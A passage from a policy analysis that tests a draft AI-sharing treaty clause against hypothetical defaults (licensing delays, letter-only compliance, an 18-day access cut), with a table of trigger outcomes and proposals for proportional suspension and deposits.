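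Only the compute trigger is met, because only the compute promise contains the word "usable". The shortfall is 45% of 40, or 18 points, so the recipient may suspend 18% of its contributions. The repaired clause would require other aid to stay at its earlier level, evaluators to receive the version that later goes on sale, and research places to last at least six months. The provider would then fail all three obligations completely, and the shortfall would rise to 58 points, which would allow the recipient to withdraw. The slow answers would still pass every listed test, so the recipient could challenge them only under the general clause.

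**An 18-day access cut.** The provider orders its developers to disconnect foreign users, as the United States did in June 2026, and lifts the order after 18 days. The interruption exceeds the tolerance band on day 16, but the provider has another 60 days to cure it and needs only two or three, so no trigger fires, even though users went without the model for longer than the treaty allowed.

Suppose the order also locked out the four evaluators for their last five working days, and the developer launched its new model at home on schedule. The evaluators would have completed 40 of their 60 evaluator-days. Under the draft, the developer could offer the missing 20 after the launch and count them as a cure, even though they would come too late to serve as a warning.

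| Case and obligation | Clause as drafted | Result | Repaired clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing delay: compute | Fires on 31 August | Mistaken firing | Does not fire, but the provider owes the lost hours |
| Letter only: compute | Fires on 31 August | Correct | Fires |
| Letter only: model access | Does not fire | Missed default | General clause only |
| Letter only: payment | Does not fire | Missed default | Fires |
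| Letter only: evaluation | Does not fire | Missed default | Fires |
| Letter only: research | Does not fire | Missed default | Fires |
| Access cut: model access | Does not fire | Missed default | Fires on day 15 |
| Access cut: evaluation | Does not fire | Missed default | Fires at launch |

The draft clause is triggered once by mistake and misses six defaults. Four of the missed defaults are in the case of compliance in letter only, and they occur because those promises have no usability test. The mistaken trigger and the two missed defaults in the access case come from the fixed 60-day cure period. Sixty days is reasonable for chips if the clause allows an extension, but it makes the 14-day limit on interruptions meaningless, and nobody can cure a missed evaluation once the model is on sale. The 10% tolerance is too generous for payments. If the AI companies' revenue were $200 billion,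 the provider could withhold $100 million a year without risking suspension. The repaired clause should have no tolerance for payments, no extra cure period for interruptions and no cure for missed evaluation days after a launch.

A single index would have done no better on these cases. Under the draft's measures, it falls to 60 during the licensing delay and to 82 under compliance in letter only, so it fires in both. The 18-day cut lowers it only to 99 if model access is scored by the share of the year in which the model was available. The two-failure rule would not have fired in any of these cases, because compute is the only draft trigger that fires.

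Proportional suspension also has a weakness in the access case. Eighteen days is 5% of a year, and 5% of 20 points is one point, so the recipient could withhold only 1% of its contributions. A deposit would suit this breach better. For example, its holder could pay the recipient $5 million for each day beyond the fourteenth, or $20 million here. The payment should be low enough that no government hesitates to switch off a model it believes is dangerous.

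Under the repaired clause, one order also counts as two failures, because cutting off access stopped the evaluators too. A two-failure rule would have allowed the widest suspension in response to that order alone. Under the points system, the order adds one point for access and about three for evaluation, so the recipient's response stays close to what it lost.
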